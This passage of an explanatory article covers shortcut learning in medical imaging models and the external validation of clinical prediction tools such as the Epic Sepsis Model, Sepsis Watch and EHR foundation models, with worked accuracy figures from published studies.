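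Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise which hospital a chest X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The network used the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left and right, but hiding the tokens would not have stopped it from recognising the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of about 36 regions on average.

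A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a neural network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so the type of machine helped predict the diagnosis.

To test whether models use such clues, Zech and colleagues trained five models on sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

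| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model trained on equal rates scored lowest in the usual test and highest in Indiana. Because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, each figure in the last column could be off by about 0.09 in either direction, but the gap between the two columns grows as the rates diverge.

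#### COVID-19 models

Early in the pandemic, many developers took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their comparison images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays from journal figures and websites with 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. Their models did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models and models trained on the Spanish X-rays and tested on the first set had the same problem.

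DeGrave and colleagues then altered individual images. When they swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 in the COVID-19 image and rose by a factor of about a million in the negative one. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top edge, where shoulders usually appeared in the COVID-19 collection, and the odds rose about 700-fold. Moving random patches of the same size had much less effect. These results show that the models used the markers and the shoulders, but the figures come from single images and don't show how large the effect usually is.

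Testing a model at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray beam's direction through the body in images from new hospitals too. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both hospitals, a model that partly detects sex will keep some of its accuracy even if it has learned nothing about the lungs.

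The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. DeGrave said in a University of Washington article that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent", because hospitals usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test (Allen School, 2021). Several hospitals had installed at least one of the models, but possibly only for research. The study found a serious fault in how developers were building models, but gave no evidence that the fault had harmed a patient.

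Other COVID-19 models have performed more consistently on new data. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.82 on later patients from the model's own health system and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside collections. With the same cut-off throughout, sensitivity ranged from 45% to 52%, so the model still missed about half the cases.

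The choice of data may explain part of the difference. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that were each trained to detect one kind of shortcut. In COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, the networks showed that sharpness and contrast alone could separate the COVID-19 images from the others. They detected neither shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals, the same three used as outside tests in the 2022 study. Those collections could still contain other shortcuts, such as the patient's position.

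### Reading race from scans

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021; published as Gichoya et al., 2022) found that neural networks can tell a patient's race from a scan, which radiologists normally cannot do. Networks trained on chest X-rays identified patients recorded as Black with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 at the hospitals that supplied the training data and 0.96 to 0.98 at others. The AUROC was 0.84 for mammograms and 0.91 for hand X-rays.

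The researchers found no obvious explanation for the models' ability to predict race from medical images. Predicting race from body mass index gave an AUROC of only 0.55, from breast density 0.54, and from the patient's recorded diseases 0.61 at most. When they removed bone density information from the chest X-rays, the AUROC was still at least 0.94.

They also froze a network they had trained only to detect disease and retrained its final layer to predict race. The AUROC was 0.86, so the network had picked up information about race while learning to detect disease. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, stresses that this does not prove the network used race to diagnose disease. To show that a model relies on a feature, researchers have to change the feature, break its link with the label, or compare the same tissue or patient under different imaging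 conditions.

Banerjee and colleagues worry mainly about oversight. If a model misdiagnosed every Black patient, a radiologist checking the same scans could not see the pattern. A hospital could find it by comparing error rates between groups, but this fails if the label is biased, as it was in the spending model that Obermeyer and colleagues audited.

### Large pretrained models

Many recent image models start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from a huge number of images. Developers then adapt it to a specific diagnosis with far fewer labeled examples. Tests on tissue slides suggest that training on images from many hospitals weakens shortcuts but does not remove them.

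Laboratories stain and scan tissue in different ways, so each hospital's slides have a recognisable look. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models with a "robustness index". For the slides that a model represents as most similar, the index compares how often they share the same biology with how often they share the same hospital. An index above 1 means that biology matters more than the hospital. Only one model scored above 1, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these models got the type of cancer wrong, they tended to confuse it with other types from the same hospital.

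*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) adds that for nine of the ten models, researchers could predict which hospital a slide came from with 93% to 99% accuracy. It also cites a later comparison of 20 models, none of which was fully robust. Their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models trained on more data tended to score higher.

Large models for chest X-rays have similar weaknesses. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Sourget and colleagues tested several that had learned from images paired with text. The models again performed better on pneumothorax when a drain was visible, and all were poorly calibrated. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits X-rays to test how a model responds. Its results suggest that models trained to detect many conditions at once may treat signs of one condition as evidence of another that often accompanies it.

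Checking thousands of internal features by hand would take too long, so some researchers have begun to automate it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), AI agents look at X-rays highlighted where one feature of a pneumothorax model responds most strongly. They judge whether the feature responds to the disease or to a misleading cue, such as a drain, an electrode or printed text. This method could find many shortcuts quickly, but it suits visible objects better than diffuse signals like those for race.

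### Do corrections work at other hospitals?

Developers can try to remove information that identifies the hospital from a model. The 2026 review describes a correction by Zhang that reduced the AUROC for identifying a slide's hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The AUROC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

Another approach is to train the foundation model further so that it represents tissue the same way regardless of stain or scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that this raised the robustness index of every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. Most models then scored near 0.9 and lost fairly little of their ability to tell tissue types apart. The benchmark covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology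 foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

A model with a better index may still give wrong diagnoses in a new hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a comparison of 20 models in which performance dropped from one medical centre to another, even after researchers standardised the colours of the slides and corrected the models' internal representations for differences between hospitals.

A correction only works for the problem it was designed for. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators reweight the data to match the new patients, but this barely helps because the hospital's monitors give different readings from the first hospital's for the same patient. They need to calibrate the measurements instead. If a third hospital had the same monitors as the first but older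 patients, reweighting might be right and recalibrating the monitors would achieve nothing.

Some data sets cannot be corrected for differences between image sources. If every COVID-19 image comes from one collection and every negative image from another, a model trained to disregard the source cannot learn to distinguish the disease either, because source and diagnosis match perfectly in the data. Removing features that identify a hospital can also discard useful information if the disease behaves differently in that hospital's patients.

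### Inferring a tumour's biomarkers from tissue slides

Some cancer treatments depend on changes in the tumour's genes. Sequencing these genes is expensive, but laboratories already make stained slides of tumour tissue, so researchers train models to infer the genetic changes from the slides. In bowel cancer, these models often predict microsatellite instability (MSI), a pattern of DNA errors that arises when a tumour's DNA repair system fails. Tumours with MSI often contain many immune cells and pools of mucus, which are visible under a microscope.

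MSI often occurs together with other changes, including mutations in a gene called BRAF. A model can therefore appear to detect BRAF mutations when it is mostly detecting MSI. Suppose that 1,000 patients have bowel cancer, and 200 of their tumours have MSI:

| | MSI | No MSI |
|---|---|---|
| BRAF mutation | 100 | 50 |
| No BRAF mutation | 100 | 750 |

A model that detected MSI perfectly but used no other information to predict BRAF mutations would label the 200 tumours with MSI as mutated. It would be right for 850 of the 1,000 patients, with an AUROC of 0.77, but would do no better than guessing among patients with the same MSI status. Half of the patients it flagged would have no mutation, and it would miss all 50 mutations in tumours without MSI. If doctors used the result to choose a drug that targets mutated BRAF, 100 patients would get a drug whose target their tumours lacked, and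 50 would miss one that might help.

Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues reported a milder version of this pattern in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* (2025). They trained a model on 731 patients to predict many genetic changes at once and tested it on 645 patients from two other studies. The AUROC was 0.93 for MSI, 0.86 for RNF43 mutations, 0.78 for BRAF mutations and 0.65 for KRAS mutations. The model did best on changes that tend to accompany MSI. Among patients without MSI, the AUROC for the mutations was only about 0.60 to 0.70. One tumour with MSI and pools of mucus received a high BRAF score although its BRAF gene was normal.

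Dropping MSI from the training labels made little difference. In one group of patients, the AUROC for BRAF fell from 0.83 to 0.82. The model could still detect the immune cells and mucus, which predicted BRAF mutations.

Gustav and colleagues describe the MSI-related appearance as a combined effect of several linked genetic changes rather than simple confounding, and they found that the model also used subtler signs specific to individual mutations. The subgroup results are uncertain because only 39 patients had a BRAF mutation without MSI. But a doctor choosing a drug needs to know whether the patient has a particular mutation, and an appearance shared by several mutations cannot show that.

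A larger study led by Dawood and Minhas was more critical. It covered more than 8,000 samples of breast, bowel, lung and endometrial cancer, according to *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a March 2026 press release from the University of Warwick. The models' accuracy fell substantially when the researchers compared only similar patients, such as those with high-grade breast cancer or those with MSI. For some tasks, the models were just over 80% accurate, while predictions based only on the tumour's grade, which pathologists already record, were about 75% accurate. Minhas says the models should not replace molecular tests, though they may still be useful for research and for deciding which patients to test.

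The evidence is much stronger for MSI. In Gustav and colleagues' study, the AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.94 in outside groups of patients. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies in which sensitivity was 90% and specificity was 86%. If 150 of 1,000 tumours had MSI, a model with those figures would flag 254 tumours, 135 of them correctly. A laboratory could then run the molecular test on only the flagged tumours, about a quarter of the total, but it would miss 15 tumours with MSI.

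The same review rates predictions of KRAS, NRAS and PIK3CA mutations as too inaccurate for clinical use but BRAF predictions as accurate enough. The BRAF rating is hard to reconcile with the results among patients without MSI.

### Diagnosing kidney disease from laboratory values

Models that use laboratory values can also fail when they meet unfamiliar data. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease with the records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. The 24 inputs included creatinine, haemoglobin, urine findings and appetite. All five had an AUROC of 1.00 on the 61 patients held back for testing.

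Eniolade then applied them to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, and their AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, little or no better than guessing. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was about 70 percentage points or more. The models also produced a set of possible diagnoses for each patient, designed to include the correct one 90% of the time. In Boston, the set included the correct diagnosis for only 21% to 25% of patients.

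About 24% of the Boston patients had kidney disease, so these figures suggest that most of the models gave nearly everyone a positive diagnosis. In Vellore, 62.5% of the patients had the disease. The Boston records also lacked seven of the 24 inputs, including appetite and several urine findings. Eniolade filled these in with typical values from Vellore, so every Boston patient had the same value for each of the seven.

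The task should have been easy, because Eniolade classified the Boston patients by an estimate of kidney function calculated from creatinine, age and sex, and creatinine was one of the inputs. Ranking the patients by creatinine alone would probably have given a high AUROC. The label was also imperfect, because a low estimate during one hospital stay can reflect a temporary illness.

These results illustrate a failure but do not measure how often such failures happen. The Boston data were a free 100-patient sample published for teaching and testing software, and only 23 of the patients used had kidney disease. Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test and says it does not estimate how the models would perform in a real clinic.

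Eniolade also cites the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which predicts whether a patient's kidneys will fail and has performed well in several countries. In studies of patients whose data were not used to develop it, its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90. Those studies measured the inputs for every patient, so a hospital that fills in missing tests with another hospital's averages cannot assume the same accuracy.

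## External validation in other hospitals

Before installing a model, a hospital needs to know how accurate it will be for its own patients. External validation tests a finished model on patients from a place or period that its developers did not use. Unlike a stress test, it uses patients and their records without selecting or altering them. The result therefore reflects every weakness that matters in that hospital, but does not separate their effects.

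The Epic Sepsis Model is the best documented case because several research groups have tested it in different hospitals. Their results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how they defined sepsis, which patients they included and how they counted alerts.

### Version 1 in Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's own documents had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare. At the hospital's cut-off of 6, the published figures imply this table:

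| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was correct. Only 183 of the 843 patients it correctly flagged did not receive antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

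Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. It said their cut-off was low, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, but that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

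The point about the 183 patients is fair, and a hospital might think 38 quick assessments reasonable for each of them. The point about the cut-off is weaker, because the hospital had chosen 6 from within Epic's recommended range, and a higher cut-off would have missed even more cases than the 67% missed at 6. The choice of cut-off also cannot explain an AUROC of 0.63, because the AUROC does not depend on it.

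A better explanation is that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified it from billing codes. The Michigan team used the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria, or a diagnosis code combined with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of one another. One of the Michigan researchers told University of Michigan IHPI that Epic's analysis was not wrong but called its definition "imprecise and not the one that is clinically meaningful". In another hospital study, which Dutta and colleagues cite, version 1 of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.83 with a definition based on diagnosis codes. The AUROC also depends on when the scores are taken. Kamran and colleagues later obtained 0.87 at the Michigan hospital by counting every score until discharge, including those after sepsis had begun.

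The Michigan team also complained that hospitals were relying on confidential performance documents that no outside scientist had reviewed. Epic replied that its customers could see the full formula and the accuracy figures. An editorial published with the study warned that hospitals may be unable to check more complex models themselves, in which case developers would have to publish enough detail for others to check them.

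### Why accuracy varies between hospitals

A later study compared version 1's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less ill.

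Results for version 2 at Mass General Brigham fit this explanation. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95 for emergency patients whom the triage nurse had rated less urgent, and 0.74 for those who needed immediate care. The AUROC was 0.92 among patients who went home from the emergency department and 0.75 among those who were admitted.

Adding patients who clearly don't have the disease to a study can raise a model's AUROC without improving the model. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis and 900 seriously ill patients without it, and the model ranks the sepsis patient higher in 75% of pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.75. The researchers then add 2,100 people who came in with sprains and other minor complaints, and the model ranks sepsis patients above them in 95% of pairs. The AUROC rises to (900 × 0.75 + 2,100 × 0.95)/3,000, or 0.89, but the model is no better at distinguishing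 sepsis from other serious illnesses on the wards, where a doctor may most need help.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), by researchers at the Northwell Health hospital group, pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction models, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports average AUROCs of 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.79 for the Deterioration Index, 0.76 for the end-of-life index, 0.70 for the readmission model and 0.62 for a model that predicts missed appointments. These averages were consistently lower than Epic's own figures, and for the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models, they fell below Epic's reported range of uncertainty.

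Epic replied that most of these studies tested its first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. This is a reasonable defence of version 2, but version 1 was still in wide use when the review's search ended in August 2025. The average of 0.65 is also a poor guide for any one hospital, because the studies differed greatly in their patients and methods. Tuttle and colleagues cite results for version 1 ranging from 0.47 to 0.83.

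### Version 2 in four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. To compare the four health systems fairly, they found the cut-off at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
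| Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median length of visit | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. The outside results for version 2 roughly matched those of its developer, Epic, which had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own.

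The cut-offs in the table differ enough that one hospital should not copy another's. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's cut-off of 37, and Emory would have had many more alerts with Michigan's 14. One reason the cut-offs differ is that each health system had retrained the model on its own patients.

The hospital with the highest AUROC again did not have the most reliable alerts. MetroHealth had an AUROC of 0.92, but only 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. MetroHealth's high AUROC may be partly due to its many brief visits, half of which lasted less than about five hours. Wong and colleagues also suggest that the model is better at detecting infections present on arrival than those that develop in hospital. At Michigan, 39% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department,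 compared with 72% at Emory.

In calculating the 60% sensitivity, Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice about early scores and excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count. Counting these patients as missed lowers sensitivity to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. These lower figures may exaggerate the harm, because staff probably already suspected an infection in many of these patients. Still, a hospital that is slow to take blood will have more patients whom the model cannot help.

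The same cut-off can also work much better for some patients than for others in the same hospital. Tuttle and colleagues applied version 2 to 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, with a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Among patients under 34, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases and flagged fewer than 1% of patients without sepsis. Among those over 69, it caught 67% of cases but flagged 32% of patients without sepsis. The older patients had ten times the rate of sepsis, so some difference is appropriate, but staff on a geriatric ward would get many false alerts. Accuracy was similar for men and women and across racial groups. Wong and colleagues likewise found no group for which the model did much better or worse than the group's sepsis rate would suggest.

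### Judging a visit or judging a score

Encounter-level evaluation counts a prediction as correct if the model raised an alert at any time before sepsis began. In Oregon, a quarter of the patients the model correctly flagged had first reached the cut-off more than 81 hours before onset. An alert at nine on Monday morning would count as a success if sepsis began on Thursday evening, even though a doctor called to the bedside on Monday might have found nothing wrong.

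In prediction-level evaluation, each score is correct or incorrect depending on whether sepsis followed within a set time. Suppose a patient develops sepsis at 20:00, and her score is above the cut-off from 9:00 to 10:00 and then stays below it. At the encounter level, this counts as a success with 11 hours' warning. At the prediction level, with a limit of eight hours, the scores from 9:00 to 10:00 are false alerts because sepsis was more than eight hours away. If the model produces a score every 15 minutes, the roughly 32 scores from noon onwards are misses.

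Wong and colleagues used both methods, with the same cut-offs. The ranges cover the four health systems.

| | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result per visit | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Each score, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75–0.86 | 25–44% | 2–4% |
| Each score, sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 22–42% | 3–5% |
| Each score, sepsis later in the visit | 0.72–0.83 | 19–31% | 13–26% |

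If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. One patient can trigger several of these alerts, since someone who stays above the cut-off for three hours produces about 12 high scores. If sepsis at any later point in the visit counts, the figure falls to between four and eight.

The right time limit depends on what the alert is for. If it puts a patient on a list for closer observation, it does not matter much whether sepsis comes in six hours or sixty, and Wong and colleagues suggest the longest limit for such uses. A short limit is more realistic for an alert meant to bring a doctor to the bedside immediately.

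### The Tufts results

At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found that the model's AUROC was 0.86 when measured per hospitalisation and 0.62 when measured per prediction. There were 6 false alerts for each true one by the first method and 24 by the second. Clinicians did not see the model's alerts during the study.

To calculate the figure of 0.86, the researchers compared each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began with the highest score during the entire stay of each patient without sepsis. This makes the model look better than it is, because the researchers can choose those eight hours only once they know when sepsis began, and they don't count any earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alert, as half of them left within 4.7 hours.

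Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC of 0.62 by averaging the AUROCs for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission. They gave more weight to the hours with more patients. For each hour, they took every patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

#### Why other hospitals had higher figures

The Tufts result of 0.62 is well below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found with a limit of four hours, and the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found with a limit of eight. Tufts used Epic's general version of the model, while the other health systems had retrained theirs on local patients, which may explain the difference. Tuttle and colleagues expect that retraining would improve their results.

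But retraining probably does not explain the whole gap. The encounter-level AUROC at Tufts was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the four retrained systems. If the general version were much worse at detecting sepsis, that AUROC should have been low too.

How researchers average the results probably matters a great deal. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, and scores were also highest at the start. If researchers pool all the predictions, a model can therefore get a higher AUROC just by giving new arrivals higher scores. Suppose 1,000 patients have been in hospital for three hours, and 20 of them are about to develop sepsis. Another 1,000 have been there for 50 hours, and two of them are about to develop it. A useless model gives everyone in the first group a score of 20 and everyone in the second a score of 5. Its AUROC is 0.50 within each group but 0.71 when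 the groups are combined, because most of the cases are among the new arrivals.

The hour-by-hour method compares patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time, so a model gains no advantage from data on how long each has stayed. This test is stricter and arguably fairer, since doctors already know who has just arrived. Zech and colleagues found a similar advantage in chest X-rays, where identifying the hospital was enough to rank most patients correctly.

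Tuttle and colleagues also identified organ failure with a shorter bedside score than the one used in the four-system study. Measuring the benefit of retraining would require running the general and retrained versions on the same patients with the same method, which nobody has done yet.

#### Does counting by visit always flatter a model?

The direction of the error depends on whether patients with or without sepsis stay longer. At Tufts, patients without sepsis left quickly, but in intensive care the opposite can happen. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues studied patients in Berlin in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*. Patients without sepsis had more chances to reach a high score because their records were often longer than those of patients with sepsis, which ended when sepsis began.

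To correct for differences in how long patients were observed, Do and colleagues cut each record without sepsis at the time when a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had fallen ill. The encounter-level AUROC, which is based on each patient's highest score, then rose by 0.08, although the model had not changed. The AUROC based on every score hardly changed. Do and colleagues therefore prefer to evaluate every score, which also comes closest to how a monitoring system works. An encounter-level AUROC is hard to interpret unless researchers also report how long patients with and without sepsis were observed.

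### Muting repeated alerts

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one, so that staff do not receive the same warning every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours, the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

Early false alerts may block later useful ones. For example, a patient might arrive at 10:00 with a fast pulse and a score of 30, which triggers an alert. A nurse checks her and finds no infection, but the system sends no more alerts until 18:00. If she worsens at 16:00 and her score reaches 60, nobody is alerted. Patients who later develop sepsis often have such early alerts, so muting tends to affect the patients who most need to be identified.

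The figure of 0.53 does not prove that muting harms patients. It counts a muted score as if the model had predicted no risk, but a nurse who has already received one alert may watch the patient more closely. A hospital could also allow a new alert during the muted period if the score rises sharply.

Without muting, the number of alerts can be unmanageable. At a cut-off that Do and colleagues set to catch 80% of sepsis cases in Berlin, patients without sepsis produced an average of 0.55 alarms an hour, or 264 a day in a unit with 20 such patients. Muting for four hours reduced this to 0.14 an hour, or about 67 a day. It did not make the alarms more informative, since patients with sepsis produced only slightly more, at 0.18 an hour. Wong and colleagues similarly found that muting version 2 for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

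### Sepsis Watch in Ohio and an American model in Berlin

Some models do well in hospitals they were not developed for. Duke University's health system developed the Sepsis Watch model for its own hospitals in North Carolina. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites.

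This is a strong result from a large sample, and the small variation between sites is as encouraging as the average. But emergency departments are the easiest setting for a sepsis model, because so many of their patients have minor problems. Version 2 of the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.90 in an emergency department study that Dutta and colleagues cite. Valan and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.177 to 0.252. This measure is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, so false alerts would still outnumber true ones at most useful cut-offs. Dutta and colleagues found 0.24 for version 2.

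Do and colleagues trained a neural network on intensive care records from Boston, where its AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next six hours was 0.84. When they applied it without changes to 40,132 stays in eight intensive care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin, the AUROC fell to 0.67. For some warning times, a simple regression model performed as well as or better than the neural network in Berlin, although the network had been clearly superior in Boston.

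Several differences could have caused the drop. Among patients without sepsis, 38% in Berlin were on drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 12% in Boston, so in Berlin they were harder to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The inputs also included which measurements were missing, and this depends partly on local habits, as Pike found with the timing of tests.

The definition of sepsis also changed, because the Berlin records contained no laboratory cultures. Do and colleagues instead inferred an infection from at least three days of antibiotics. In Boston, only 74% of patients with sepsis had received antibiotics for that long. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the new definition, but the study cannot show how much. A hospital without the data to define an outcome properly will have the same difficulty judging any model it buys.

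### Moving large pretrained record models

Many developers hope that much larger models, similar to the foundation models used for images, will transfer more easily to other hospitals. These models learn from the coded histories of millions of patients how to condense a patient's history into a list of numbers. A hospital can then fit a small model that uses those numbers to predict whatever outcome it needs.

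Prediction models give mixed results when other hospitals use them without local training. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) describes a model trained on intensive care records from Boston that had an average AUROC of about 0.65 on outside data sets. Further training on local data raised this by 0.20 to 0.25. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) reports that a model from NYU Langone in New York kept some ability to predict new diagnoses when applied to Stanford's records, but models trained on enough Stanford data performed better.

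One obstacle is that hospitals use different codes for the same drug or test. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports that more than 20% of the codes did not match when the developers moved their model to Stanford's data. After they aligned the codes, the model needed only a handful of local examples to outperform its competitors.

In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) tested a model trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients at a children's hospital in Toronto and a general hospital in Boston. At each hospital, they fitted a simple final layer to local outcomes and compared the adapted model with boosted trees trained only on local records. The table gives the average AUROC for eight outcomes, including death, readmission and abnormal blood results.

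| | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model with a local final layer | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model after further local training | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the gains in the last row were large enough to rule out chance. The Stanford model's main advantage was that, after further training on each hospital's unlabeled records, it needed just 128 labeled examples to match boosted trees trained on all the labeled examples. That could help a small hospital, or any hospital that wants to predict a rare outcome. But the boosted trees remained better at predicting long stays, with an AUROC of 0.866 in Toronto against 0.839 for the best version of the Stanford model.

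In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) later tested the same Stanford model in Italy, using it to predict length of stay from 81,371 admissions to a hospital in Pavia. They could translate 98% of the Italian diagnosis codes into ones the model could use, but only 36% of the drug codes. Predictions built on the model explained 70.5% of the variation in length of stay, compared with 68.5% for a method that counted the codes in each record.

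That small advantage was uneven. Much of the overall figure comes from differences between departments, since a typical surgical patient stayed two days and a typical rehabilitation patient 22. Counting codes worked slightly better within rehabilitation and oncology. It also worked better for patients with several admissions, where one might expect a model designed to read long histories to do well. Nicora and colleagues consider the errors too large for clinical use.

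In *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Zheng (2026) argues that clinical models lose accuracy in new settings so consistently that the cause must lie in how developers build them. The tests of unchanged models support this view, but the Toronto and Boston results show that local training can restore much of the lost accuracy. Hospitals that train a shared model locally each end up with a different model that nobody has tested elsewhere.

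*Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) describes a model with 4.3 billion parameters that Epic pretrained on its pooled patient records to simulate how a patient's history might continue. The model's AUROC for predicting death was between 0.821 and 0.942, depending on the setting. Its developers say they still need to check its calibration in individual hospitals and its performance in new settings.

### Is any model ever validated?

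In 2023, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues published *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Taken literally, the title means that no number of successful tests can establish that a model will work in the next hospital.

The accuracy of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model varied widely between hospitals, although they all used the same weights. The results for version 2 changed with the patients, the definition of sepsis and the method of counting, so anyone who calls the model validated should specify all three.

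Earlier tests of a model at other sites are still useful evidence. Sepsis Watch worked at all four Summa sites, and the Kidney Failure Risk Equation has performed well in several countries. If a hospital's patients and measurements are similar to those in the earlier tests, it has better reason to trust a model with that kind of record than one that only its developer has tested.

Local testing is also imprecise when a hospital has few cases. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' trial, which serve rural areas, together had 31 sepsis cases in five and a half months under the surveillance definition. If a model caught 18 of 30 cases, its measured sensitivity would be 60%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. A small hospital would need years of data for a precise estimate, and by then its patients or its version of the model might have changed.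 It may do better to combine its own results with those from similar hospitals than to rely on either alone.

### Accuracy and better care

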